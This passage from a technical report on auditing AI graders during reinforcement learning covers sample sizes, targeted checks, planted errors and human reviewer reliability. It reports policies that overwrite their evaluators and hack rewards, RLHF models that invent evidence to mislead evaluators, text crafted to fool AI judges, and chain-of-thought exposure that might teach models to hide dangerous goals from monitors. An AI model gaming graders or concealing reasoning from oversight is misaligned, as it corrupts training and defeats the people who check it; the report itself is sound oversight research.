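
| Judge's false positive rate | s − a | Human checks alone | Correction formula | PPI++ |
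|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | ±3.7 points | ±2.1 points | ±1.8 points |
| 30% | 0.65 | ±3.7 points | ±3.9 points | ±2.7 points |
| 75% | 0.20 | ±3.7 points | ±12.4 points | ±3.5 points |

With the judge in the middle row, the correction formula does slightly worse than ignoring the judge. With the judge in the bottom row, it more than triples the margin of error, while PPI++ gains very little. A developer who has a random sample of human labels therefore has little reason to use the correction formula on its own.

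### How much human work AI grades can save

Kim turns these ideas into a sample-size formula. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without any AI help, and N the number of items the AI judge has rated. R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions, which runs from 0 if the AI ratings predict nothing to 1 if they predict perfectly. The formula, rearranged, is:

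human ratings needed = n* × (1 − R²) ÷ (1 − R² × n* ÷ N)

With 2,000 AI ratings and an R² of 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 60 ÷ 0.93, or 65 human ratings. As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the number of human ratings needed approaches n* × (1 − R²), here 60. Adding more AI ratings can't reduce it below that. Even 400 AI ratings achieve much of the saving, reducing the human ratings needed to 93.

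The result depends heavily on R², which the developer has to estimate from a pilot study. If the pilot gives 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings provide the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. For the judge with a false positive rate of 30% in the table above, R² is only 0.47, so matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 112 human ratings even with 2,000 AI ratings.

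Choi and colleagues tested how often using an AI judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models answered MMLU-Pro questions and judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, the researchers calculated how many human labels direct checking and the correction formula would each need for the same precision. The formula needed fewer labels in only 6 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark that includes images.

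The largest saving came from using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which took about 31% fewer labels than direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. A judge can be right most of the time just by accepting nearly every answer from a policy that is usually correct. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time, but its s − a is zero.

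Because AI judgments also cost money, using the judge in the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $30 an hour, a label that takes a person five minutes costs $2.50, which is above the threshold in four of the six pairs.

The study's assumptions mostly favour the judges. The label comparison allows unlimited AI judgments and lets the auditor choose the best mix of correct and wrong answers for calibration, although in practice nobody knows which answers are correct before reading them. However, the study tested the correction formula, which wastes labels, as the table above shows. The judge in the table's middle row would break even by the study's measure, but with PPI++ it makes each human label worth 1.9 labels. The result of 6 in 56 therefore shows only how rarely AI grades help when auditors use the correction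 formula.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that applies to a much wider range of methods. AI grades can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − R²). If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, R² is at most 0.5, so AI grades can at most double the effective number of labels, however many grades the developer adds.

The proof applies when grades are yes-or-no, humans label a uniformly random sample, and the method gives the right answer on average. In the proof, a judge is no more accurate than the model if its verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. This comparison makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

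Kim's example reduces 200 ratings to 65, a factor of three, without contradicting this limit, because it assumes an R² of 0.7, which a yes-or-no judge can reach only if it makes fewer mistakes than the policy. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit that covers such judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four, and one that makes a quarter as many, by at most a factor of eight. By the same rule, reducing 200 ratings to Kim's floor of 60 requires a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the policy. If the policy is wrong on 20% of tasks, the judge has to be right on at least 88% of them.

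These are upper limits, and measured savings are usually lower. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, and found that it stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on a test of chatbot responses. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly. In the earlier applications they reviewed, AI grades rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

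Larger savings are still possible when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in factoring a number. On other tasks, the savings tend to shrink during training. A judge that is wrong on 10% of items might save a lot of human work while the policy is wrong on 40%, but it can at most halve that work once the policy is wrong on 10% or fewer.

These savings all apply to measuring the policy's true pass rate. To reduce the human labels needed to measure the grader's own error rate, a developer needs a signal of which verdicts are wrong that costs less than human review, and a second judge is the obvious source. In the earlier example, two judges with overlapping errors were each wrong on 80 of 1,000 items and disagreed on 64. Their disagreement predicts the first judge's errors with an R² of only 0.16, so using it could cut the human labels needed by at most 16%. If the judges'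 errors were independent, it could cut them by up to 41%.

### Looking at the results before the audit ends

The margins so far assume that the developer fixes the sample size in advance and calculates the result once. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes false alarms more common, because each look is another chance for bad luck to push the result past the test's threshold. An auditor who applies a 5% test to the accumulated results at ten evenly spaced points has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

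An anytime-valid method keeps its guarantee however often the auditor looks at the results. Many such methods use imaginary bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a grader's error rate is 2%. Before each check, the gambler stakes 1% of the money on the verdict being wrong, at odds of 49 to 1. A wrong verdict multiplies the money by 1.49, and a right one multiplies it by 0.99. If the rate really is 2%, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the 2% claim as soon as the money reaches $20. If the true rate is 8%, that takes about 140 checks on average.

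To get a range of plausible error rates instead of testing a single rate, the auditor runs a similar bet against every possible rate and keeps those that the bets have not ruled out. Statisticians call the resulting series of ranges a confidence sequence.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with AI grades. For each new item, the method estimates how uncertain the human label is and sets a probability of sending the item to a person. It keeps that probability above zero and weights each human label by 1 divided by the probability, as in Kim's design. The auditor can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough.

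In simulations with 10,000 items, the researchers set human review at 5% to 20% of items, or about 500 to 2,000 labels. They also measured how often a DeepSeek model's choices agreed with people's on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses. The true rate was about 62%. The new method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a 10-point range (roughly ±5), while the strongest earlier method needed about 1,100. A 7-point range took about 1,970 labels with the new method. For a 10-point range on two other datasets, it needed 15% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on the political leaning of articles and 17% fewer on misinformation.

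These savings are relative to other anytime-valid methods. The margin formula gives about 362 labels for ±5 points on Chatbot Arena if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, ignores the AI grades and looks at the results once. Being able to stop at any time more than doubled the human work. In the simulations, with about 2,000 labels, the range was 5.4 points wide with continuous monitoring and 3.4 points wide with a single look at the end. An anytime-valid audit is most useful when a grader may be far above the tolerated error rate, because the auditor can then stop early. A fixed sample takes less human work for a routine measurement.

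Gao and colleagues also tested the method with judges that were biased, closely correlated, or all misled on the same 8% of items, and its ranges remained reliable. The guarantee comes from random selection, so the quality of the judges affects only how many labels the method needs. But the guarantee assumes that human labels contain no errors and that all items come from the same source. A policy changes during training, which breaks the second assumption, so an auditor who pools a month of checks estimates an average that may hide a recent rise in errors. Starting a new sequence of checks for each saved version of the policy avoids this, but each sequence needs its own labels.

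### What an average error rate hides

An average error rate does not show whether the grader's errors are random or depend on a feature that the policy can learn to produce. More checks would make the estimate of the rate more precise but would not answer that question.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 10% of all responses and wrongly rejects another 10%. The pass rate then equals the true rate of correct responses and needs no correction from prediction-powered inference, even though a fifth of the training scores are wrong. An audit should therefore report false positives and false negatives separately.

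An error rate averaged over different kinds of item can also hide errors concentrated in one kind. For example, Xin's rule checker accepted off-by-one answers only when the numbers were large.

Auditors can look for such patterns by fitting a statistical model to the audit data. *Skewed Score*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian generalised linear models. These predict each score from facts about the grader, such as whether it is a person or an AI judge, and about the response, such as its length and which AI model wrote it. The fitted models give an estimate of each bias and a range of plausible values for it.

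For example, suppose people pass 60% of short responses and 64% of long ones, while the AI judge passes 61% and 79%. The 4-point gap in the people's grades suggests that long responses really are slightly better. The judge's gap is 18 points, so about 14 of those points are length bias.

Measuring the difference between two groups' error rates takes more checks than measuring one overall rate. The 865 checks that measured a 10% error rate to within 2 points would measure the difference between long and short responses only to within about 4 points, even if half the responses were long. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take nearly 3,500 checks. Measuring the effect of a rare feature takes even more. If 1% of responses contain a certain phrase, a random sample of 865 includes about nine of them, too few to measure how the phrase affects the grader's error rate.

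The model can also estimate only the biases someone has thought to include. Response length is an obvious one, but few people would have listed the word "goblin" before OpenAI's researcher noticed it.

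## Choosing what to check, and tests that need no reading

If 1% of responses contain a suspicious phrase, an auditor would have to draw about 20,000 responses at random to find 200 that contain it. A program can find 200 in seconds. Selecting responses deliberately saves a lot of reading, but the selected responses don't represent the whole run, so their error rate is not the run's error rate. Some tests need no reading at all, because a program can alter a response or plant a bad one and record the grade it receives.

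### Taking a few items from every group

A training run draws its tasks from many environments, and each may have its own tests, rubric or answer key. Suppose a run uses 200 environments, the grader is broken in one of them, and an auditor has time to read 600 rollouts. The auditor can draw the 600 at random from the whole run or take three from each environment. The table gives the auditor's chance of seeing the fault at least once with each method.

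| Environment with the fault | Share of its rollouts affected | 600 random checks | 3 checks in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | all | 95% | 100% |
| Average size | half | 78% | 88% |
| Average size | one in ten | 26% | 27% |
| One-tenth of average size | all | 26% | 100% |
| One-tenth of average size | half | 14% | 88% |

A random sample will probably miss a small environment, but three checks in each environment will always include it. If the grader fails on every rollout in one environment, a single check in each of the 200 environments will find the fault, while 200 checks drawn at random would find it 63% of the time in an environment of average size. Checking by environment hardly helps when the grader fails on only one in ten of an environment's rollouts, because three rollouts are too few to show such a fault reliably.

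Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The groups can also be grader versions, languages, ranges of response length or stages of the run. An auditor can define groups only by recorded features, so grouping gives no special protection against a fault tied to a feature nobody thought of.

### Finding local faults while measuring the overall rate

A sample with equal numbers from every environment contains too many rollouts from the small ones. To estimate the error rate of the whole run, the auditor has to weight each group by its size:

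overall error rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the run × error rate found in the group)

Suppose 20 large environments supply 90% of the rollouts and 180 small ones supply the other 10%. The grader is wrong on 5% of rollouts in the large environments and 20% in the small ones, so its overall error rate is 6.5%. Checking three rollouts per environment means checking 60 from the large environments and 540 from the small ones. On average, the grader will be wrong on 111 of these 600, or 18.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Weighting the results by each environment's share of rollouts brings the estimate back to 6.5%, but with a margin of error of 5.0 percentage points, because only 60 of the checked rollouts represent 90% of the run. A random sample of 600 rollouts from the whole run would have a margin of 2.0 points.

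The auditor can serve both aims by adding checks in the large environments, where most of the rollouts are. With 400 more checks there, the margin falls to 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for a purely random sample of 1,000. Guaranteeing three checks in every environment therefore widens the margin by only 0.3 points.

Choi and colleagues measured how much less accurate an audit can be when it splits its labels equally between groups. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits that used 200 human labels to estimate the model's accuracy. The true accuracy was 80.54%, and they repeated each audit 5,000 times. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group and 2.46 points with numbers proportional to group size. Most answers had similar confidence levels, so an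 equal split used many labels on groups that contained very few answers.

An ordinary random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping at all. The equal split would have needed about 3.4 times as many labels to match the precision of the proportional split. The theoretically best split, which also accounts for how much correctness varies within each group, reduced the error only to 2.41 points.

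Kim reports what looks like a much larger benefit from choosing well how to split human ratings between groups. In one example, an AI judge has rated two groups of 500 responses. Its ratings predict human ratings well in the first group (R² of 0.8) and poorly in the second (R² of 0.3). Taking 33 human ratings from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 human ratings without AI help. Taking 150 and 45 gives that precision too, but requires 195 human ratings instead of 94.

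The design with 195 ratings is unusually wasteful because it puts most of the human work where the AI ratings are already reliable. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings by Kim's formula, so the best split saves only 7%. The largest saving over a single rate in Kim's examples is 12.9%, and it requires a judge that is very reliable on one group and nearly useless on the other. An auditor estimating an overall rate loses little by sampling in proportion to group size. The better reason to over-sample small groups is to find faults in them.

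### Looking where errors are likely

An auditor looking for exploitable false positives can start with high-scoring rollouts. The most important are those that passed when the rest of their group failed. If one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.29 for each when three pass. A lone pass therefore has a large effect on training, and it is also more suspicious, because the policy usually fails that problem. Once the policy has learned the exploit, however, whole groups pass together, so the auditor should also check problems whose pass rate has jumped.

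Disagreement between graders also helps locate errors. In the earlier example of two judges with overlapping errors, the first judge was wrong in half of their disagreements, compared with 8% of a random sample. Checking only disagreements would miss the errors they shared. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study the answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly wrong, which suggests starting with the verdicts of the grader that accepted them.

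The policy's stated confidence is a less reliable guide. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, and all were overconfident, one by 59.6 points. An auditor who reads mainly low-confidence answers will see too few of a model's confident errors, which may be the ones most likely to persuade an AI judge.

A program can also look for sudden changes in the policy's wording. Suppose it compares 10,000 rollouts from each of two saved versions of the policy, and a phrase appears in 100 of the earlier ones and 200 of the later ones. For any given phrase, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30. If the program compares 10,000 phrases, hundreds may pass that threshold by chance, but a gap of 100 would still stand out. The same program can track response length, language and the number of empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment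 in which 88% of a judge's false positives were empty outputs, so counting empty outputs would have exposed the problem. This kind of comparison would also have picked up OpenAI's creature words, although someone would still have had to decide that they were a fault.

Late training deserves extra checks because the policy has had more time to find the grader's weaknesses, and people will use its final versions. Software faults can also appear late. Redwood Research reports that the earlier of the two errors that exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning was concentrated near the end of training.

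Auditors can choose tasks as well as rollouts. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers examined 16 sample solutions to each programming task before training and used them to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false positives. This was the study in which false positives barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, so it shows that auditors can find weak tests with little effort, but not that repairing them produces a better model.

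LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively") is an OpenAI sampling method for safety evaluations. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a logistic classifier can turn those numbers into a probability, such as the chance that a conversation is unsafe. The name suggests a repeated cycle. The reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier, which takes little compute, is trained on those labels, and its predictions determine which conversations the reasoning model labels next. This approach could also help an auditor find more examples of a known grading fault, but it would be less useful for faults unlike the examples already found.

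### Why some checks must stay random

Every method of targeting leaves some rollouts almost unread, and auditors cannot assume that the grader scored those correctly. Suppose a program flags 15,000 of 150,000 rollouts as suspicious, and auditors read only from those. They learn nothing about the other 135,000. If they also read 300 of the others at random and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate there, or 1,350 rollouts. Any error they find is one the program missed, and they can change the program to search for similar ones.

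An auditor can instead give every rollout some chance of selection, with a higher chance for suspicious ones. Each checked rollout is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of selection, as in Kim's method. The lowest chance should not be too small. If a rollout with a 1 in 1,000 chance were selected and the grader had got it wrong, that one error would add 1,000 to the estimated total.

OpenAI checks a random sample of activity when it monitors AI agents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes this screen to an AI reviewer, to find what the probes missed. This is not a human audit, and it looks for misbehaviour by agents instead of errors in grades. Frontier reinforcement learning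 runs skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

### Before, during and after a run

A grader is easiest to fix before training, when no policy has learned from its errors. A developer can run the current policy on each task a few times, read what passes, and repair or remove the worst tasks. Automated tools can do part of the repair. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's repair loop, which ran its proposed changes in isolated containers, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

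An audit before training cannot show what the policy will learn to write, so checks have to continue during the run, when the grader can deteriorate quickly. In one run of majority-vote training that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training score kept rising. At five minutes each, reading 50 rollouts from the start and 50 from step 260 would have taken about eight hours and very probably revealed the drop.

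A policy that fails to cheat early in training may still succeed later. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Their first attempts failed and they returned to ordinary solutions, but they later tried again and succeeded. One model eventually exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts. This happened most readily when the policy earned few rewards from ordinary solutions, which is a reason to keep checking the hardest tasks.

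Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a grader's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Those two measurements would show whether the grader got worse but not when, so a developer who may need to return to an earlier version also needs checks in between. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks how often its systems flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses the results in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. Those flags concern the policy's behaviour, so a developer would still need to check the grader separately.

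The last chance to check a model's outputs is before they become training data for another model. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained reward hacking, then gave them reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. A similar share of models, two of eight, learned to hack without those examples, but their performance only stopped improving. Removing the examples that had not earned their reward honestly prevented the inherited hacking. At a rate of 1.2%, an auditor who could recognise the hacking would need to check 249 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

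### Changing a feature that should not matter

An auditor can test whether a grader favours some feature by changing only that feature in a set of responses and having the grader score both versions. If the change doesn't affect quality, the scores should match. Nobody has to judge whether the responses are good, because each one is compared only with its changed version. Xin's rewritten answers were a test of this kind, and so is swapping the order of two responses to detect position bias.

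Suppose an auditor adds "Certainly" to the start of 1,000 responses, and the grader changes 30 verdicts from fail to pass and 10 from pass to fail. If the word had no effect, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, and 30 or more of the 40 changes would be from fail to pass only about once in 900 tests. The word almost certainly makes the grader more likely to pass a response.

An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. The auditor should therefore have it score some unchanged responses twice to see how much of any change in scores is ordinary variation.

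Developers can also build such a test into the grader. On the logic benchmark where models listed labels one by one, researchers tried what Gupta and Joshi call an isomorphic verifier, which accepts an answer only if it still works when the problem changes in ways that preserve its logical structure. For example, renaming the objects in a puzzle breaks a memorised list but not a general rule. The verifier kept the training score close to true performance.

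The main difficulty is changing only one feature at a time. Adding two paragraphs to an answer to test for length bias may also make it more repetitive or more helpful, so a different score might be justified. Somebody should read a small sample of the pairs to confirm that the original and altered answers are equally good. The auditor must also think of a feature before testing it, though a program can test hundreds of candidates, including phrases that have recently become more common.

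### Planting known errors

The opposite test makes a change that should alter the verdict. An auditor can give the grader an empty answer, a sum that is off by one or a program that only prints the expected output, and record how often it accepts them. Because the auditor made each error, they already know the right verdict. If the grader rejects all 60 planted errors of one kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on its false positive rate for that kind. The developer should keep the planted items out of the training update so that the policy doesn't learn from them.

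Errors that people invent may differ from those a policy would find, so researchers have also searched for a judge's weak points automatically. Gupta and Joshi used the judge's output probabilities to find short pieces of text that lead it to accept wrong answers. These raised the false positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper limit, because a policy might never produce such odd text. More realistic additions fooled judges based on Llama models 27.5% to 58% of the time, and those based on Qwen and Gemma models at most 23% of the time.

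The researchers then trained the judge to reject the text they had found. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original average. The training also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other text that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A developer who tests a grader with planted errors therefore needs new examples after every repair, because reusing the old ones shows only that the grader still recognises them.

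### Scanning the graders' inputs

When developers can define a fault exactly, a program can check every item for it, and the sample sizes in the previous sections no longer matter. One such fault is exposing the policy's chain of thought to a grader. A developer can compare the text each grader received with the reasoning the policy wrote and flag any overlap, or insert a random string into the reasoning during a test run and search the graders' inputs for it. Both methods can miss reasoning that other software has summarised or reworded, and neither can detect a fault that nobody has defined.

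In May 2026, the month after Anthropic disclosed similar errors, OpenAI reported that AI graders had been able to read the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for several released models. It found this by running an automatic detection system it had built on past training runs. Redwood Research published a review of a draft of the report. The review quotes OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete rollouts), but gives no share for the other models. Redwood found it unclear whether the 1.5% refers to the whole run. If it does, about 200 random checks of the exact grader input would have had a 95% chance of revealing the exposure.

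OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a reader of the chain of thought can learn about the model's behaviour, and found that it stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has published data and code for its monitorability tests, although some of the tests rely on private data.

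In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning and looked for changes in several of its properties, such as how confident it sounded. These properties did not change with the amounts of training OpenAI tried. All but one of the experiments showed graders the reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected released model did.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its main objection was that the tests could detect a large effect but could not rule out a small one that still mattered. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning may disagree on, say, 3% of responses just because their instructions differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of scores, the tests might not be able to distinguish that change from the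 ordinary disagreement.

A small effect could matter because training runs are so large. Redwood guessed this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought even a tiny fraction of such a run might involve more training than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines.

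Redwood also described a narrower possibility, in which the policy mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader lowers its score only in those. They would make up about one in 67,000 of all trajectories (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the exposure had led the models to suppress such statements.

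Comparing more scores would help only up to a point. If ordinary disagreement is 3%, an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 4% takes about 5,300 responses in each comparison, and the same chance of distinguishing it from 3.1% takes about 460,000. No person has to read them, but grading them with AI would be expensive, and a rare effect could change disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points.

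A targeted test would take much less work. A developer could write an admission of a dangerous goal into the reasoning of a few hundred rollouts, leave the answers unchanged, and see whether the grader's scores fall. That would show whether the grader penalises such admissions, but not whether the original policy made any or learned to hide them. Redwood asked for training experiments aimed at the second question.

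### What developers disclose about human audits

OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend cleaning training data with both AI agents and manual review, and hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article mentions no minimum amount of manual review.

We found no figure from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or any other major developer for the share of graded rollouts that people recheck, though one may exist in their many technical reports. The published numbers measure other things, such as the 5% of agent activity that OpenAI selects for AI review or the share of episodes in which a known fault occurred.

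Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what a developer chooses to explain. Redwood Research struggled to assess important claims in OpenAI's draft until OpenAI added answers to Redwood's questions. Even then, Redwood said the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively. Reporting only the audit rate would not settle such doubts either, because 1,000 checks of random items support different conclusions from 1,000 checks of flagged items.

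## How reliable the human checkers are

The sample sizes in the previous sections mostly assume that the human checker judges each item correctly. But people press the wrong key, judge answers in fields they don't know, and accept the AI's grade when they can see it. Careless mistakes usually make a grader look worse than it is, while deferring to the grader makes it look better.

### How often people agree

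The usual test of human labels is to have two people judge the same items separately. The share of matching labels can be misleading when nearly every item deserves the same label, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students used screenshots and a record of each action to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. A second student independently judged 30% of the runs. For one agent, the two students agreed on 89.2% of those runs, with a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. For another, they agreed on 98.6%, but kappa was only 0.86. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement, probably because that agent nearly always failed.

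People agree less on long, technical records. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for an agent's failure. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three raters, was 0.91 on customer-service and similar tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks, which averaged 120. On 8% of the programming runs, no two annotators chose the same step. The programming runs were longer and more technical, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made them harder. A grader audit is closer to deciding whether a run succeeded, which is easier than finding the step that made it fail.

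Human checkers can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow and they have good reference material. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security decided whether 50 reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities, and they agreed on all 50.

### When people agree and are wrong

Two people can agree and both be wrong, as two AI judges can. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert reviewed 30 agent runs that human annotators of an existing benchmark had marked as successes, and rejected eight (27%). In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 12% to 46%. The researchers also drew the sample from a selected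 group of runs, so 27% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark.

In a larger test from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers checked 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual ratings matched the researchers' high-quality labels 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched 80.6% of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have matched about 90% of the time, so the workers tended to be wrong about the same sentences.

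One shared weakness may be a preference for polished writing. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset for responses that people had given full marks while giving very low marks to similar ones. An AI model reviewed 70 suspicious pairs and confirmed 18 contradictions, including cases of invented citations and wrong dates. The researchers suggest that raters favour fluent, well-formatted fabrications. But no person verified the 18 cases, and the search targeted suspicious ones. The researchers also name fatigue as a weakness of human labelling but do not measure it.

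### Experts and non-experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, compared non-experts with AI graders on tasks that experts had already scored. It measured each grader's average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale. On questions about specialised biology, three research assistants with at most introductory college biology had an average error of 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1. On school essays, the average error was 0.159 for three administrative assistants and 0.134 for GPT-4.1. The AI grader also cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders.

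This was a small pilot. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage in biology shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Its advantage on essays was 3 points and remained significant. The comparison also treats the experts' scores as correct, so it does not measure how often experts are wrong.

In an audit, a less accurate grader may end up checking a more accurate one. If those research assistants had audited GPT-4.1's biology grades, many of the errors they reported would probably have been their own. Dev and colleagues recommend using AI graders to replace or support non-experts in large evaluations. Non-experts can still find many grading faults that take no knowledge of biology to notice, such as accepting an empty answer or rejecting a correct one because of a full stop.

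Expert judgement does not settle every question either. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI models, measured by a form of kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. A low value may mean the model is wrong or the aspect has no clear standard. Developers who use a rubric should measure agreement for each criterion, because a high average can hide a criterion on which the labels mean very little.

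### Answers that training has made more convincing

Training can also make wrong answers harder for people to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

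No person scored the model during training. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

The researchers then had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per story question, and ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions. In the table, the false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

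| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before → after | Human false positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing between the two answers. The trained models invented evidence or quoted the stories selectively, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

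In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code and challenged its main conclusion. They found that the reward models never received the stories, so these models could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. The policy received only the start of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that wasn't enough to answer the question. Training could therefore do little except make the arguments more persuasive. The software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

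The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer base model and full access to the stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two settings. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considered the missing information part of a realistic design, but the paper did not mention it.

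The 2024 experiment is thus weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and dispute only this demonstration of it. The human results still matter for audits because they show how people in a hurry respond to a persuasive wrong answer, whatever made it persuasive. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around fifteen minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. An auditor with more time might do much better, but would also check fewer items.

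### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant could save checkers some of that time. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to critique AI-written code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone, but Jain and colleagues note that these teams did not outperform the model overall.

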